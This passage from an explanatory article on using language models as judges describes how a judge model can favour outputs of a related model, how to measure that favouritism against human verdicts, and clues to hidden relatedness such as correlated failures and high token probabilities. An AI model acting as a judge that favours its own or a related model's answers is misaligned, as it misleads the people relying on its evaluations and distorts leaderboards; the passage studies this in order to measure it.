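The human verdicts are needed to detect the error in the fourth case. The two judges agree, so the leakage score is zero, but both are wrong by 10 points. This could happen if B had been trained on A's output, or if both judges scored a certain style higher than people do.

Error Bias resolves the last case by distinguishing general inaccuracy from favouritism. It is zero if judge B errs on a quarter of all pairs, regardless of which student deserves to win. It is 14 points if B errs only in favour of its own student, giving that student about 14% of the comparisons that A's student should have won.

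Detecting a smaller bias requires a larger sample of human verdicts. If a judge and the human majority disagree on a quarter of pairs, 100 human verdicts are enough to measure the judge's bias to within about 10 points, and 400 to within about 5. Detecting a bias of 2 points, which could still reorder a close leaderboard, would take about 2,400.

### Undisclosed training data

The main obstacle to fair judging is that developers rarely disclose whose output their models learned from. A model from another company that judges GPT may still have trained on GPT's answers, directly or through a third model. A judge described as "unrelated" therefore often just has no known relation to the model it judges. The rubric study describes defining and measuring relatedness as an open question, and counts only models from the same family as related.

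Kuai and colleagues looked for pairs of models that fail together more often than the difficulty of the questions predicts, giving most weight to easy questions. For example, if two models each miss 10% of a set of equally easy questions and their errors are independent, both would miss about 1% of the questions, so 5% would be suspicious. The higher a pair scored on this measure, the less reliable one model's approval of the other tended to be, compared with its approval of models in general. The correlation was 0.51 across 18 models and 0.44 on a separate set of mathematics problems.

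Unusually high token probabilities can also suggest that a judge is related to the model it is evaluating. In the panel that Awuni and colleagues studied, judges gave each token of a related model's text about twice the probability they gave to tokens from other families. Such high probabilities are worth investigating when the two models are supposedly unrelated, but many commercial models don't reveal them.

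Neither clue can establish that one model descends from another, because models may resemble each other after learning from the same web pages. With human labels on each model's answers, researchers can measure the judge's error without knowing its cause, but people generally have to label a new sample for every new model.
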